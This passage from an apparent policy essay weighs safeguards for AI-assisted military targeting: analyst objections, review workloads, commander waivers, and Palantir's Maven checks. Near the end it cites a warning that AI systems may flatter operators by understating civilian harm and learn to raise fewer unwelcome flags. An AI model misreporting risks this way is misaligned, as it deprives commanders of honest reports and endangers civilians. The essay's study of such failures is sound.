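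A tool that Palantir demonstrated before the war, the Collateral Concern Check, could help. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how it searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings. The operator chooses the distance and the data to search, but the tool always searches the no-strike list. A command could add past objections to that data. A note from 2019 about a new fence would then appear whenever somebody proposed a strike within, say, 200 meters of the fence, even if databases gave the site different names or numbers. The entry should also include the result of any review, so that staff don't have to settle the same doubt again.

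Full anonymity is difficult in a small strike cell because colleagues can often guess who raised a doubt, and a reviewer may need to ask the objector what he saw. Withholding the name only from the commander would still let the reviewer question him. Protection from reprisal has to cover honest mistakes because whistleblower law mainly protects people who report evidence of wrongdoing, and a doubt about a building is seldom evidence of wrongdoing.

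The rule on waivers is a response to the Minab strike, before which commanders ignored alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If a commander had to sign and give a reason for each target, 400 waivers at one minute each would take almost seven hours. The delay is useful because a commander who doesn't have seven hours can postpone the doubtful fixed sites or ask for enough staff to check them.

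### Two hundred nominations a day

Invented numbers give a rough idea of the workload. Suppose software nominates 200 targets a day and 5 percent are wrong, which makes 10 wrong and 190 right. Analysts object to 60 percent of the wrong nominations and 10 percent of the right ones:

0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 190 = 6 + 19 = 25 objections.

Six of the 25 objections are correct. If each review takes 30 minutes, the day's objections take 12.5 hours, so one reviewer position staffed around the clock would be busy about half the time. If objections arrive at random, they wait an average of about 16 minutes before review begins. At 1,000 nominations a day, there would be 125 objections, which would take 62.5 hours to review and require at least three reviewers on duty at all times.

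Before the war, American staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days, Berliner Zeitung reports, when similar work had once taken weeks or months. If "a few days" meant five, they faced roughly two hundred targets a day, and one reviewer at a time could have handled the objections at these rates. But there could have been many more objections, given how many old records the databases had flagged.

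An objector who is right only 24 percent of the time still provides useful evidence, because the chance that the nomination was wrong was only 5 percent before the objection. In the earlier example, the threshold for a pause was about 1 percent for a planned strike on a building and 25 percent for a fleeting target. On these figures, an objection should automatically suspend a planned strike. For a fleeting target, it falls just short of the threshold, so it should go straight to the commander without stopping the attack. Specific evidence, such as a playground in the video, could easily raise the chance of error above 25 percent.

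Four of the ten wrong nominations draw no objection. They are among 175 unchallenged targets, so an unchallenged target has about a 2.3 percent chance of being wrong. A force that treated a lack of objections as clearance would miss these four every day.

### Flooding and delay

Protecting objectors makes objecting less risky, so people may object much more often. Suppose that in the same example they object to 80 percent of the wrong nominations and 30 percent of the right ones. There would be 65 objections a day instead of 25, and only eight would be correct. Reviewers would spend 20 more hours a day to consider two more errors. The chance to stop a wrong strike justifies ten hours of review for each additional error. The greater danger is that commanders will lose patience with the channel because about seven in eight objections are wrong.

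Sorting objections by severity and urgency would reduce the review load. "This may be a school" would go ahead of "there's a better place to aim", and a strike due tonight would go ahead of one due next week. With 125 objections a day, a five-minute first look at each would take about 10 hours. If 50 of them then got a full half-hour review, the total would be about 35 hours rather than 62.5. But reviewers would make mistakes in a quick sort. If they dismissed a tenth of the 30 correct objections, three wrong nominations a day would go back on the list with a note that the objection had been considered.

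Delay is the more serious objection for many officers. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. He also said planners had told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

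Deptula attributed those 45 days to restrictions, which for some targets included having to be completely certain that no civilian would be harmed. A half-hour review with a deadline requires much less. The military also leaves time for such a review. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people reviewing a planned target would normally look at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They could usually answer an objection raised before this check without delaying the strike. The ICRC adds that slowing down can itself protect civilians, citing US Army guidance on "tactical patience".

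If the deadline passed without an answer, the target would come off that day's list unless the commander signed a waiver. This default puts pressure on the command to staff the review office properly, since it loses a strike whenever an answer is late. But an overworked office could also hold up good targets, and commanders might then sign waivers routinely.

Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At the original rates, 10,000 nominations a day would produce 1,250 objections and 625 hours of reviews, which would require 53 people working twelve-hour shifts. However, he argues that important targets in such a war would often be far from civilians, such as in deep bunkers. A force could limit automatic suspension to targets near places where people live, work or study. Most objections to striking missile silos and warships would then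 be treated as ordinary advice.

### Command responsibility and box-ticking

Commanders might also feel less responsible for a strike once a review office has cleared it. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the British research institute RUSI insists that commanders and analysts must answer for errors that harm civilians, however much of the work is automated. A reviewer who could permanently cancel a target would take part of the decision away from the person accountable for it.

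The procedure can avoid this by limiting the reviewer to a finding, such as "the building has had a separate entrance since 2016, and its use is unknown". The commander still decides, but with the finding on record. In the earlier blame formula, the signed waiver raises the blame for following a wrong nomination, at least for the commander. It should also protect a commander who had good reasons, because those reasons would be in the log.

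Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one accountable person, but this could go wrong if that person has little control over the process. A major whose name is on 300 engagements a day may only be there to take the blame. The person named should have the authority to hold a strike and enough time to use that authority.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Reviewers may learn that rejecting objections pleases everyone, and a log of 30-minute reviews would not show whether they had thought about the targets. The ICRC warns of a human "rubber stamp" on machine outputs, and a busy review office could become another.

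Regular sampling would help reveal this. In the example with 200 nominations, a separate team could spend five hours a day examining ten unchallenged targets. At an error rate of 2.3 percent, it would find a wrong nomination about every four days if it recognized every error. The team could also reopen some objections that reviewers had rejected. If it found errors much more often than expected, the command would know that analysts were staying silent or reviewers were approving targets without proper scrutiny. The results would also show how often the software was wrong, provided the team used evidence that the software had not already processed.

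### What Maven's new checks could contribute

Software can check every target, has no career at risk, and could catch some of the errors that no person objects to. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence and flag contradictions or reasons against striking a target.

Albergotti's sources suggest another improvement. By common practice, reviewers who noticed something odd about a site would send it for analysis by computer vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. But reviewers with only outdated information have little reason to notice a problem. It would make more sense for the software to compare old and new pictures of every fixed target, and for people to examine the ones that changed. The software could find changes such as the new walls and soccer pitch at Minab.

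Automated checks can also miss risks to civilians. The Collateral Concern Check can find a school only if the school is in the data the operator selected. Palantir's engineers acknowledged that the no-strike list can be out of date and suggested adding phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers. But people in a war zone may have no working phones, and an enemy can plant false posts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that advanced AI systems may produce output that pleases operators, for instance by understating civilian harm. A model trained on which flags staff accept could come to raise fewer unwelcome ones.

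Earlier AI targeting also gives reason for caution. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. The increase does not prove that Maven caused the harm, because the number and kind of strikes also affect civilian harm. But anyone who claims that automated checks protect civilians should be able to show a reduction in harm somewhere.

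A flag from Maven should therefore go through the same procedure as an analyst's objection, with a reviewer, a deadline and a signed waiver. Commanders reportedly waived the databases' warnings before the war, and they could have dismissed more accurate flags from better software just as easily.
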